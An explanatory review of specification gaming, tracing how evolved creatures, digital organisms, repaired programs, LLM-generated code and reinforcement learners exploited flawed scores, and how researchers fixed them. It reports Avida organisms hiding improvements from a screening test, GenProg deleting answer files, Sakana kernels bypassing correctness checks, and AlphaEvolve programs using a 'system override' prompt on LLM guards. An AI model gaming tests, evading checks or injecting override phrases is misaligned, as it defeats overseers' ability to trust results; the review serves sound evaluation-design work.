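Ventrella adjusted the weights several times before the results satisfied him. Once he had found reasonable ranges, he could more easily get figures that moved along while other parts of the body kept the head steady. With a reward for head height, some became upright and almost human in shape, except for a large tail that supported them as a third leg. Another resembled a six-legged horse that walked sideways. The figures had no sense of balance, so sustained walking on two legs was close to impossible however he set the score.

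His fix first produced a useless result and then, after more tuning, roughly what he wanted. The tail and the sideways gait didn't interfere with his purpose, because he had left the rest of the body free to evolve in any way that worked.

### One push, then drifting

Taylor and Massey found it surprisingly difficult to define a good score even for moving forwards. In their swimming runs, they first scored each creature by the distance its centre of mass moved during the test. Many runs produced creatures that gave one initial push, drifted and soon slowed to a halt.

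One push can beat steady swimming if the test is short. Water resistance in their simulator grew with the square of speed. In the simplest version of such a model, a creature that starts at speed *v*₀ and then drifts for a time *t* covers the distance

*s* = (1/*k*) ln(1 + *kv*₀*t*)

where *k* measures the strength of the resistance. Take *k* as 1 per metre and a push that gives a speed of 2 metres per second. After 10 seconds the creature has drifted about 3 metres, while a steady swimmer at 0.25 metres per second has covered 2.5. After 50 seconds the drifter has covered only 4.6 metres and the swimmer 12.5. Taylor and Massey used tests of between 10 and 50 seconds. They thought that longer tests might have favoured repeated pushes in at least some cases, but longer tests also made every run slower. And however long the test, they could not be sure that a creature would go on swimming once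 it was over.

Sims had given more weight to speed near the end of the test, which apparently worked. In the example above, the drifter covers about 20 centimetres in the last two of ten seconds and the swimmer covers 50, so a score based on those two seconds ranks the swimmer higher. Taylor and Massey tried this kind of score and saw some improvement, but their populations still got stuck with one-push creatures fairly often.

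Steady swimmers probably appeared too late. Most creatures in the first generation barely move, so one that is still drifting slowly at the end of the test beats nearly all of them, and its descendants soon fill the population. Taylor and Massey described this as a local optimum. Neither they nor Sims reported how many runs got stuck, so it isn't clear whether the same fix worked better for Sims.

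The researchers also made good swimmers easier to evolve. When the computer generated the first creatures, the researchers could raise the chance that a controller would contain an oscillator, a component whose output repeatedly rises and falls and so tends to produce repeated strokes. Their muscles moved a joint towards a chosen angle instead of applying a force directly, as Sims's did, and early experiments suggested that this made useful movements evolve much faster. Another idea was to divide the population into groups that only partly mixed, so that one early success could not take over the whole population, but they had not tested this enough to judge its effect.

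Measuring speed over several stretches of the test also raised the question of which direction should count. If movement in any direction earns the same score, a creature can score well by swimming in circles. If only one direction counts, someone has to choose it, and a good swimmer that heads the other way scores badly. Sims had dealt with circling by using the greatest distance from the starting point. Taylor and Massey found such decisions fairly easy to make, but each one made the score more complicated than they had expected.

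Creatures could exploit even a measure based on their position. In some runs, they started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without continued movement. When this trick appeared early, the population sometimes struggled to evolve beyond it. Taylor and Massey tried several other measures, including the distance moved by the body part that moved least.

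Suppose a chain of five equal parts unfolds so that one end stays in place and the other parts move 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. Its centre of mass moves 2 units, but its least-moved part moves 0, so unfolding scores 0 by the new measure. A swimmer whose whole body travels 2 units scores 2 by either measure. The new measure still rewards a creature that pushes once and then drifts, because all its parts move. To exclude both exploits, a researcher would have to combine the new measure with extra weight on late speed. Taylor and Massey don't give a separate result for measuring the least-moved part.

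Whatever score the researchers used, there often seemed to be a way for creatures to do well on it without behaving as the designers had hoped. The researchers still called the problem "not insurmountable", because a more careful score could presumably detect and penalise every undesired behaviour. But they had not built such a score, and their own attempts had dealt with tricks they had already seen.

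Taylor and Massey also had reservations about the effort involved. They wanted to describe a behaviour in general terms and have the computer produce creatures that showed it, but a long and detailed score, adjusted after every unwelcome result, puts much of the design work back on the researcher. Simple scores sometimes produced real swimmers and crawlers, however, and they concluded that they had at least partly achieved their goal.

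Both the scores and human choice contributed to that success. Taylor and Massey often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if interesting or unusual creatures seemed to be evolving. They did this to obtain variety, but it also let them drop a run that had settled on a dull trick. The paper does not report how often the same scores would have produced the published creatures without this intervention.

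## Digital organisms that adapted to screening and energy rules

Taylor and Massey looked at their populations and dropped the dull ones. An automatic test can do this far faster, but evolution can exploit the test. The clearest example is Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. Its organisms evolved ways around two versions of a test meant to stop them from improving. In PolyWorld, a simulated world of animal-like creatures, the flaw was in the energy rules.

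### How programs reproduce in Avida

Charles Ofria, C. Titus Brown and Chris Adami began developing Avida in 1993 as a tool for experiments on evolution. Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* describes each organism as a short program running on its own simulated processor. Its genome is a list of typically 50 to 1,000 instructions, drawn from a set of 26. To reproduce, the organism sets aside some memory, copies its instructions into it one by one, and splits off the copy. Mutations occur when the copying instruction occasionally writes a random instruction instead of the right one. Avida then places the offspring in one of a fixed number of cells, killing any organism already there.

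Avida also gives organisms a faster processor if they output the correct result of certain calculations, called tasks, on numbers they receive as input. The standard tasks are nine logical operations. One, AND, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever both have a 1. A later Avida study, *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, reports that AND takes at least nine instructions in the right order. An organism with twice the processor speed executes twice as many instructions in the same time, so it can make about twice as many copies.

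Avida records which tasks an organism performs while it is copying itself, but rewards them only when parent and offspring separate, by changing the speed of both. Ofria and Wilke explain that with immediate rewards, some mutants could perform tasks without ever dividing, take all the processor time and stop replication in the population.

Avida checks only whether an organism's answer is right, not how the organism got it. The input numbers originally had 16 binary digits, and Ofria and Wilke report that organisms quickly evolved to guess, which often took less time than calculating. They don't describe the guesses, but a program could guess at AND by always outputting zero. If the inputs are random, each digit of the correct answer is 0 three-quarters of the time, so this program would be right about once in 100 attempts with 16-digit inputs and once in 10,000 with 32-digit inputs. The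 developers lengthened all inputs to 32 digits and mention no later guessing. They found this flaw easy to spot and fix, but warned that others would be harder.

### A test that removed improved mutants

Ofria ran into a harder problem while studying evolution at high mutation rates. An organism can leave many descendants by copying itself quickly, or by having a genome that still works after most mutations, a property called mutational robustness. Suppose one organism makes ten copies, of which 20% work, while another makes six, of which 50% work. The slower organism leaves three working offspring and the faster one leaves two.

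Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria, a co-author, wanted to separate this effect from the benefit of performing tasks, so he tried to prevent any improvement in replication rate. After every mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population.

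The test removed only mutants that were faster than their parents, so mutants that were slower or appeared dead passed. Ofria could hardly have removed these too, because he was studying how organisms cope with harmful mutations.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the test, but in the population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

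A single response of this kind disables the test for a whole lineage. Once a program stops on the test's inputs, its measured rate is zero, as is that of every descendant that inherits the response. Zero is never faster than the parent's rate, so any later improvement passes too. This could explain why the rates stayed flat for a while before they rose, although Lehman and colleagues don't trace the individual mutations.

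Avida's test environments also cannot reliably identify dead programs, because no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually replicate, a limit known as the halting problem. Ofria and Wilke say the software therefore treats an organism as dead if it has not replicated within a set time.

One detail differs in an earlier account in the magazine Discover (2005), where the organisms stopped processing numbers when they met the test's inputs. An organism that did only this would lose its task rewards but could keep copying itself at an ordinary speed. Either response would have passed, because the test removed only mutants that were faster than their parents.

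### Random inputs and the odds of passing

Ofria's first fix was to give the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the population, so organisms could no longer respond to one familiar set of numbers. Lehman and colleagues say this improved the situation, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms' next exploit was to perform a rewarded task only some of the time.

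A program can do this using only the randomness of its inputs. If it performs the task only when its first input is larger than its second, random inputs will trigger the task about half the time, both in the test and outside it. In about half of all tests, such a mutant looks no faster than its parent and survives. It can then perform the task in the population and earn a faster processor.

Let *q* be the probability that an organism performs the task on any one occasion. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *q* and earns the reward on a later occasion with probability *q*. If the two occasions are independent, the probability that it does both is

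*q*(1 − *q*)

The product is zero for an organism that always performs the task, because the test always catches it, and for one that never does, because it never earns anything. It is highest, at one quarter, when *q* is one half.

Testing each mutant several times, and removing it if any test showed an improvement, would have helped less than one might expect. If a mutant shows an improvement with probability *q* in each independent trial, the probability that it shows none in *k* tests but does show one afterwards is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ, which peaks at *q* = 1/(*k* + 1).

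| Probability of performing the task (*q*) | Passes one test, then gains | Passes three tests, then gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

With three tests, the best value of *q* drops to one quarter. With nine, it is one tenth, and an organism still passes them all and benefits about 4% of the time. Extra tests favour organisms that perform the task less often and make success rarer, but never impossible.

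This simplified calculation counts only one later gain, but a surviving lineage can gain repeatedly, and its mutated descendants must pass the test again. The best *q* in a real population would also depend on the mutation rate and the size of the reward. Lehman and colleagues give one half only as an example and report no measured frequencies. Repeated gains make even a small leak serious. If one lineage leaves 10% more surviving offspring per generation than another of the same size, it will be about 117 times as large after 50 generations.

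### Tracking replication along lineages

Ofria finally solved the problem without a separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, eliminated any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Both earlier versions used an organism's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour in the population. With fixed inputs, the organism could behave differently in the two places. Randomising the inputs removed that difference, but an organism could still skip the task by chance during the test and perform it afterwards. Lineage tracking measured replication in the population itself. An organism that performed a task half the time was safe when it skipped the task, but gained nothing. The system removed it once its replication rate was about to rise above that of its ancestors. The chance of gaining without detection was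 therefore zero for every value of *q*.

Avida's delayed rewards may have made this easier. An organism's new speed takes effect only when it divides, so the software can calculate the speed before the organism has used it to make any extra copies.

Tracking also dealt with differences between the test environment and the normal one that random inputs had not removed. Ofria and Wilke note that a test environment runs each organism alone and doesn't properly reproduce the supply of limited resources. In principle, a program could respond to either difference, as earlier programs had responded to the fixed inputs. Programs evolved to pass a fixed set of software tests can exploit similar gaps between the tests and ordinary use. Ofria didn't have to find and close each gap, because he measured what he wanted to control. Few experimenters can do that, but Avida keeps a complete record of every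 organism, which no biologist could do for a flask of bacteria.

There is little evidence that the fix worked. The Discover article mentions neither the random inputs nor the lineage tracking, and it quotes Ofria as saying he can't get the organisms to stop adapting. He may have found the solution later, or the journalist may have left it out. Lehman and colleagues give the full sequence 13 years after that article, but they give no replication rates from before or after the fix.

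They connect the case with a 2001 study of evolution at high mutation rates. Neither that study's abstract nor Ofria and Wilke's summary of it mentions a test that removed faster mutants. According to the summary, the researchers evolved each of 40 strains for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. In most pairs, the strain evolved at the high rate copied itself more slowly. The researchers then made the two strains in each pair compete, leaving out pairs in which the low-rate strain was not clearly faster. The slower strain always won if the mutation rate during the contest was high enough.

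This design could separate robustness from speed without a screen, because if the strain that replicates more slowly wins, speed can't be the reason. The 2001 results therefore support the idea Ofria was investigating, but they don't independently confirm what happened with his test.

### Free energy for newborns in PolyWorld

Larry Yaeger, a researcher at Apple Computer, built PolyWorld to find out whether complex behaviour would emerge in a simulated ecology without anyone programming it. The world is a flat plane where food grows. The creatures see their surroundings in colour, and a small neural network turns what they see into seven basic actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, adjusting their field of view and lighting up part of their bodies. Every action uses energy, and a creature that runs out dies. Two creatures reproduce if they overlap and both try to mate at the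 same time.

Yaeger, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes a fitness function that operated only while a population was getting started. It gave creatures credit for eating, mating, moving, living a full life and dying with energy in reserve. If too many creatures died, the system could breed replacements from the fittest so far. Once the creatures replaced their own dead through mating, the system stopped creating new ones and survival was the only criterion. Some populations sustained themselves through mating from the start.

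Yaeger called several early populations "indolent cannibals". The creatures hardly moved from where they were born, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate their neighbours. In *Polyworld Movies*, a web page of recordings from the simulator, he recalls that for a while these were the only populations he got, and he began to worry.

This happened because the energy rules gave each newborn a good supply of energy without taking any from its parents. Suppose a newborn receives 100 units, its carcass yields 90, and the adults use 10 on mating, killing and eating. The adults gain 80 units and can repeat the process. Another rule increased the energy gained from killing. Each creature had one store of energy that kept it alive and another that determined its value as food. An attack drained only the first, so a victim could die with most of its food value intact.

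Yaeger introduced an energy budget that required each parent to give a newborn a share of its own energy, set by the parent's genes. The newborn started with the sum of the two contributions. In the example, the parents would give 100 units, recover 90 and use 10, for a loss of 20. Creatures could still kill and eat their young, but doing so no longer produced energy from nothing.

The behaviour became much rarer. In the original paper, Yaeger reports occasional flare-ups near the corners of the world, where creatures with poor control of their movements tended to collect, sometimes for long periods. The later *Polyworld Movies* says that clusters and moving swarms still appeared, but the static cannibal populations never returned.

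Similar colonies still emerged when Yaeger removed the food that normally remained after a death. He concluded that the colonies' chief advantage was a constant supply of mates rather than food, and in a 1993 talk, *PolyWorld*, he called the name "cannibal" something of a misnomer.

The free energy could still have mattered despite that result. Even without edible carcasses, a newborn under the old rules would have arrived with energy that wasn't taken from its parents, so a motionless colony could have kept replacing its members while using little energy. Yaeger doesn't say whether he removed the carcasses before or after he introduced the budget. If he removed them first, the two findings fit together easily, because crowding made mates easy to find, the newborns' free energy made constant mating sustainable, and the budget ended the second advantage.

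### Edge runners and dervishes

Yaeger's other populations came from different worlds, and he doesn't present them as responses to the energy budget. They can look like the next steps in a series of exploits and fixes, partly because he describes them one after another.

The "edge runners" spent most of their lives running around the border of their world. Enough died along the way to leave food on the route, and a runner could find a mate by changing speed, turning round or waiting. In one recorded population, the creatures later evolved to run for most of their lives, then stop and produce three or four offspring with passing runners. They bred so fast that they filled the world to its maximum population, which prevented creatures with other habits from reproducing.

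The "dervishes" evolved in a world without a protective border, where any creature that crossed the edge died at once. Yaeger modelled this world on Valentino Braitenberg's thought experiments, in which simple vehicles drive about on a table top. The dervishes turned in modest circles, which kept them away from the edge but still brought them into contact with food and mates. Yaeger doesn't say that he introduced the deadly edge to get rid of edge runners, though it would have put them at a disadvantage.

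### Success without a target

Ofria wanted to keep replication rates from rising, so his experiment can be judged by whether they rose. Yaeger had no particular way of life in mind for his organisms. He counted a simulation as successful if its population sustained itself by mating, and the cannibals met that standard. Their behaviour was an exploit only in that it depended on energy he hadn't meant to supply. The budget removed that energy, but there is no definite answer to whether it produced the "intended behaviour".

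Yaeger hoped for complex behaviour, and a later simulation produced some. Creatures circled food while they ate it, and groups of them moved around together. The budget doesn't fully explain this, because he had also replaced the creatures' neural networks with a more flexible design, and he never saw these behaviours with the old one. The swarms kept the main advantage of the cannibal colonies, which was that mates were always close by, but because the whole group drifted, it also reached new food.

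## Programs and networks evolved against flawed tests

Programmers test software by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. Ofria had added a test to an experiment in Avida, but in automated program repair the tests supply the fitness function. Given a faulty program and its tests, the computer searches for a change that makes all the tests pass. Most tests are meant to catch human programmers' mistakes, but an evolutionary algorithm can produce programs that no human would write.

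### How GenProg repairs software

GenProg, a repair system introduced in 2009, relies on the fact that many bugs take only a few source code changes to fix. As squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair* explains, each candidate is a list of edits that insert, delete or move code. GenProg applies the edits to the original program and runs the result on a set of tests. Some of the tests cover features that already work, and at least one fails on the original program because of the bug. Candidates that pass more tests get a higher fitness, and the search continues like any other evolutionary algorithm until it finds a repair.

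In most earlier cases, the exploit scored higher than the intended behaviour. In GenProg, an exploit and a real repair can tie because both can pass every test, and the search may reach the exploit first. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes an early example. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, had a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. Five tests covered ordinary features such as fetching a page. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether, and all five tests still passed. After the developers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. The new test presumably used POST, so a server without it would no longer pass every test.

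### Empty lists, deleted files and sleeping programs

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's version always returned an empty list, which has no numbers in the wrong order. According to Weimer, more tests led to a better repair. The slides don't list the tests, but a simple example shows why a single extra check might not be enough. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2:

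| Output | In order? | Right length? | Same numbers as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Checking the length excludes the empty list but allows a list that repeats one number. The last check completes the definition of sorting, so no wrong output can pass. A program could still pass by storing the right answers for the test inputs, unless the testers kept changing those inputs.

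In another project, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and without those files the test gave every program a perfect score, so selection could no longer favor better programs. More test cases of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a program could have deleted their answers too. Storing the answers where programs couldn't change them would have prevented this exploit.

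The third exploit got around a limit on processor use, which was there to stop programs that ran forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program does no calculation, they never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would catch them, but finishing quickly doesn't show that a program works. Weimer gives "if it completes in 10 seconds then pass" as an example of a poor test, since a program that does nothing can pass it.

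GenProg produced a "repair" for PHP, a programming language, that crashed but passed the tests. PHP's test software and GenProg's own code used different rules to read the number that reports how a program ended, so a crash counted as a pass. It was hard to say which side should fix the mismatch, and Weimer asked who would be responsible if it happened at a company. Weimer suggests asking of every test whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass. Some other programs interfered with the software that ran and supervised the tests.

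Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, write that in all three of the main cases, changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviours eventually produced working repairs. "Eventually" suggests that some cases needed several attempts, but they don't give the number of rounds or describe any later exploits. The three exploits come from separate projects, so they don't form a chain. The slides describe a working repair only for the sorting program. Weimer's published paper is a three-page abstract of the talk and doesn't describe the exploits. These cases therefore count as reaching the intended behaviour after an unknown number of successive exploits.

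A patch can be plausible, meaning that it passes the tests, without being correct. Researchers checked patches from GenProg and three other repair tools against formal specifications and found that the tools were considerably more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one. Weimer makes a similar point with a formula in which the quality of a repair is the lower of the quality of the technique and the quality of the tests.

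### Food and poison in alternating order

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks to study why a network often loses an old skill when it learns a new one. Each network received a series of foods as input, and its output determined whether it ate each one. Eating brought a reward or a punishment. The researchers randomly chose which foods were poisonous in each generation, so that each network had to learn the answers during its lifetime instead of inheriting them.

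Lehman and colleagues report that some networks did very well with almost no connections, even though they ignored most of their inputs, including those showing which food was in front of them. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly every time by eating every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the repaired experiment. Each day a network was given four foods in random order, two nutritious and two poisonous. After five days the season changed, and a different set of four foods replaced the first. The two seasons alternated for three simulated years. A network scored 1 if it ate all the nutritious items and nothing else, and 0.5 if it ate everything or nothing.

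Random order still left one regularity, because every day had exactly two items of each kind. A network that couldn't tell the foods apart could exploit this by counting the day's rewards and punishments. After two punishments, for example, everything left was safe. Working through the possible orders shows that even the best strategy of this kind is right only two-thirds of the time on average. The evolved networks did better. The researchers tested the best network from each of 100 runs in 80 new lifetimes, and the median score was 0.94 when selection also favoured networks with fewer connections and 0.78 when it didn't. The networks had a median of 35.5 and 82 connections respectively, whereas the original exploit had needed hardly any, so they had very likely learned about the foods.

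This repair took one step because it removed the useful pattern for every network at once, so the researchers didn't need to predict how a network might use the order. An extra test for GenProg excludes only the programs that fail it, and many other wrong programs may remain. This difference comes from the kind of repair, not from whether programs or networks are evolving, since protecting the answer files would have been an equally general fix. Randomness also suited this task better than Ofria's screening test, where organisms could benefit from performing a task only some of the time. A network that eats at random is right half the time, so one that learns has a large advantage.

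### When a language model writes the variations

GenProg makes its edits largely at random. In some newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model reads a few of the better programs and writes altered versions. An automatic evaluator, often called a verifier, scores the new programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Most asked for an object, such as a function or an arrangement of points, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. The paper reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding real solutions.

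It appeared in the first problem the researchers tried, which asks how large a certain ratio of integrals can be. A computer usually estimates an integral by sampling the function at a limited number of points, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the function changes wildly between those points. When the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that had an impossibly high score. They moved on without repairing the evaluator, so this case counts as abandoned.

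If the researchers tried again, they would allow only step functions of limited height with steps of a fixed width. The integral of such a function is the sum of its heights multiplied by the width, so no behaviour between the sample points goes unmeasured. This set-up improved the known bounds on several closely related problems. It might well have worked on the first problem too, but that remains untested.

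### A verifier repaired with a proof

Another problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines called edges. If a large graph has a given share of all possible edges, how small can its share of all possible triangles be? Mathematicians know the exact answer, a curve that gives the smallest triangle share for each edge share. The researchers wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve, and didn't tell the system what the problem was.

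AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 lists of numbers, each defining a graph. The researchers plotted each graph by its two shares, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and used the area underneath as the score, where smaller was better. AlphaEvolve soon produced an area smaller than the one under the true curve, which should have been impossible.

The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. For example, a graph with two equal groups of vertices, every possible edge between the groups and none within them has half of all possible edges and no triangles. A graph built the same way from three equal groups has two-thirds of the possible edges and two-ninths of the possible triangles. Halfway between these two points on the curve, at an edge share of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the smallest share any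 large graph can have is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

The researchers replaced the straight lines with a proven inequality. Let *C*(ρ) be the smallest possible triangle share for an edge share of ρ. For any larger edge share ρ′,

*C*(ρ) ≤ *C*(ρ′) ≤ *C*(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ)

The first part holds because removing edges never creates triangles. The second part limits how many triangles extra edges can add. The researchers therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and scored the area below all of these lines. In the example, this gives a value of 0.222 at the halfway point, which is much too high. Adding more graphs in between lowers the value, but never below the true curve.

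With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer. The fix worked because the inequality covers every possible choice of graphs, including choices nobody had thought of. The researchers also knew the answer beforehand. If they hadn't, they might have mistaken an impossible score for a discovery, as could have happened in the search for new carbon structures.

Georgiev and colleagues took precautions in other problems. When they looked for seven infinite cylinders of equal width that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie within a fixed cube, because AlphaEvolve could otherwise have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel. For another problem, they had a fast verifier known to let some invalid solutions through and a slower one that used exact fractions. These measures may have prevented exploits, but they don't show how AlphaEvolve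 would have responded to a fix.

### Tests that contain a language model

The team found it harder to repair tests that involved another language model. In one game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct answer, but lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point and 10 each time it questioned an "oracle", a language model with access to the function. Scoring a single program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers used a very cheap model. They had told it never to reveal the function, but some questions led it to repeat the formula. The best programs then became faster and faster at getting the formula this way.

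The researchers limited the oracle to "yes" and "no", and treated any other reply as "yes". This closed the leak and led to the intended behaviour. The evolved programs beat programs that couldn't consult a language model, but the oracle was often wrong about complicated functions, and the results were less reliable than the team had hoped.

The second game was a logic puzzle. Cheap language models played three guards, some of whom might lie, and a program could ask two questions before choosing a door. The best door hid $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs earned the full $110 every time by telling the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and the researchers reported no fix for this.

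In this game, the language model that wrote the programs had proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". GenProg's random edits could find an exploit only by chance, whereas a language model can suggest one directly. In both cases, the exploit spreads only if it scores well. But a small gap in a test may be riskier when the variations are not random.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

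*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that used language models and evolutionary search to speed up CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company said the system could make kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Each candidate kernel had to produce the right result and run quickly.

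Outsiders soon found problems. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a news story, mentions a user who measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a Twitter user's examination of some of the kernels led to the discovery of a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. For example, if the correct result is still in memory when the test looks for the candidate's result, a kernel that calculates nothing can appear correct and very fast. GenProg's deleted files involved a similar weakness, because candidates there could also affect the materials used to judge them.

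*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's response. Sakana acknowledged the memory exploit and said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It had since strengthened the code that checked and timed the kernels, to remove "many" of the loopholes. Sakana did not claim to have removed them all and gave no new speeds, so the outcome of this fix counts as not reported.

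Work from 2026 still treats the verifier as a central problem. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* applies AlphaEvolve to three mathematical problems and leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs in which agents based on three leading models repeatedly improved GPU code and other algorithms. The researchers kept a separate set of realistic tasks for evaluating the code. If a program's score rises during the search but its performance on those tasks doesn't, they can suspect an exploit before anyone knows how it works. By contrast, Sakana's error came to light only after outsiders had run and examined the kernels.

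## Shaped rewards in reinforcement learning

GenProg could usually build on partly successful programs, because a program that passed four tests out of five scored higher than one that passed three. Many reinforcement learning tasks give no such partial credit, so designers add shaping rewards for intermediate progress, such as moving closer to a goal or seeing new places in the video game Pokémon Red. But an agent can sometimes make the same progress again and again, collecting the reward each time.

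### Riding a bicycle in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, describes the balancing stage. The agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the position and movement of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell.

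In the first 151 rides of one run, the bicycle never went more than 7 metres. Later it went 30 to 40 metres at a time. Randløv stopped training once an agent could balance for 1,000 seconds, which took about 500 falls on average.

A penalty for falling can teach an agent to balance a bicycle, because a beginner falls within seconds and gets plenty of feedback, but it can't teach the agent to steer. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres from the start, and an agent that has only just learned to balance will almost never reach it by accident. So Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an online list of exploits, explains that there was no penalty for moving away from the goal and that the loop was physically stable.

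The list describes the agent as circling the goal. The loop must have been off centre, taking the agent closer to the goal and then farther away in every lap, because a circle centred on the goal would keep the distance constant and earn nothing for progress.

Suppose an agent earns one point for each metre it moves towards a goal 1,000 metres away and loses none for moving back. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. Riding in a loop that approaches the goal by 10 metres and then retreats by 10 earns 10 points a lap, so the agent matches that total after 100 laps and can keep earning points for as long as the ride lasts.

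Whether circling is worth more than riding straight to the goal depends on the discount rate γ. If the loop is narrow, 10 metres out and 10 metres back, and γ applies to each metre ridden, then at γ = 0.9999 endless circling is worth about 5,000 points and the straight ride about 950. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 53 and the straight ride about 100, so an ideal learner would go to the goal. A real learner might still circle, because a beginner can probably hold a stable curve long before it can hold a straight course.

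If the rider also loses a point for each metre it moves away from the goal, the lap earns 10 − 10 = 0. This removes the reason for circling but still allows circles, which a rider may need to turn round.

Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got their bicycle to the goal, using one neural network to balance and another to steer. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, called the trained controller's behaviour "rather drunken" and said it still couldn't ride in a straight line. In the abstract, Cook says training took 1,700 practice rides, but in the body of the paper he says it took thousands to learn balance and thousands more to learn steering. Both figures are hard to reconcile with Randløv's average of 500 falls, though the experiments may have differed. The case counts as reaching the intended behaviour because the stated aim was to balance and reach a goal.

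A similar flaw appeared when David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball. The robot learned to get to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as often as possible. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) retells the story as an example of what badly chosen shaping rewards can do. The paper offers a general remedy, but its account of the robot doesn't mention retraining, so the outcome counts as not reported.

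### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to attach a number to every state the agent can be in and to pay for changes in that number. The number, Φ(*s*), is called the potential of state *s*, and it expresses roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

on top of whatever the task itself pays. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises from −50 to −40 as the bicycle gets 10 metres closer. For the soccer robot, it could be 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Gaining contact then pays about a point and losing it costs a point, which leaves nothing to be had from vibrating.

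Without the γ, this would be the symmetric penalty from the bicycle example. The γ accounts for discounting, which makes a later loss count for less than an equal earlier gain. The table shows a bicycle that rides from 50 metres away to 40 metres away in one step and back in the next, with γ at 0.9 per step. It compares the discounted totals for this lap with those for a hypothetical bicycle that stands still for two steps.

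| Shaping reward | One lap | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per metre gained, no penalty | 10 | 0 |
| 1 point per metre gained, minus 1 per metre lost | 1 | 0 |
| Potential-based | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Under the symmetric rule, the lap earns 10 points and then loses 10, but the loss is discounted to 9, so circling still gains 1 point. Under the potential-based rule, the first step gives 0.9 × (−40) + 50 = 14 points and the second gives 0.9 × (−50) + 40 = −5, which is discounted to −4.5. Standing still for the same two steps gives 5 points and then another 5, discounted to 4.5. Both total 9.5 points, so the shaping reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the lap.

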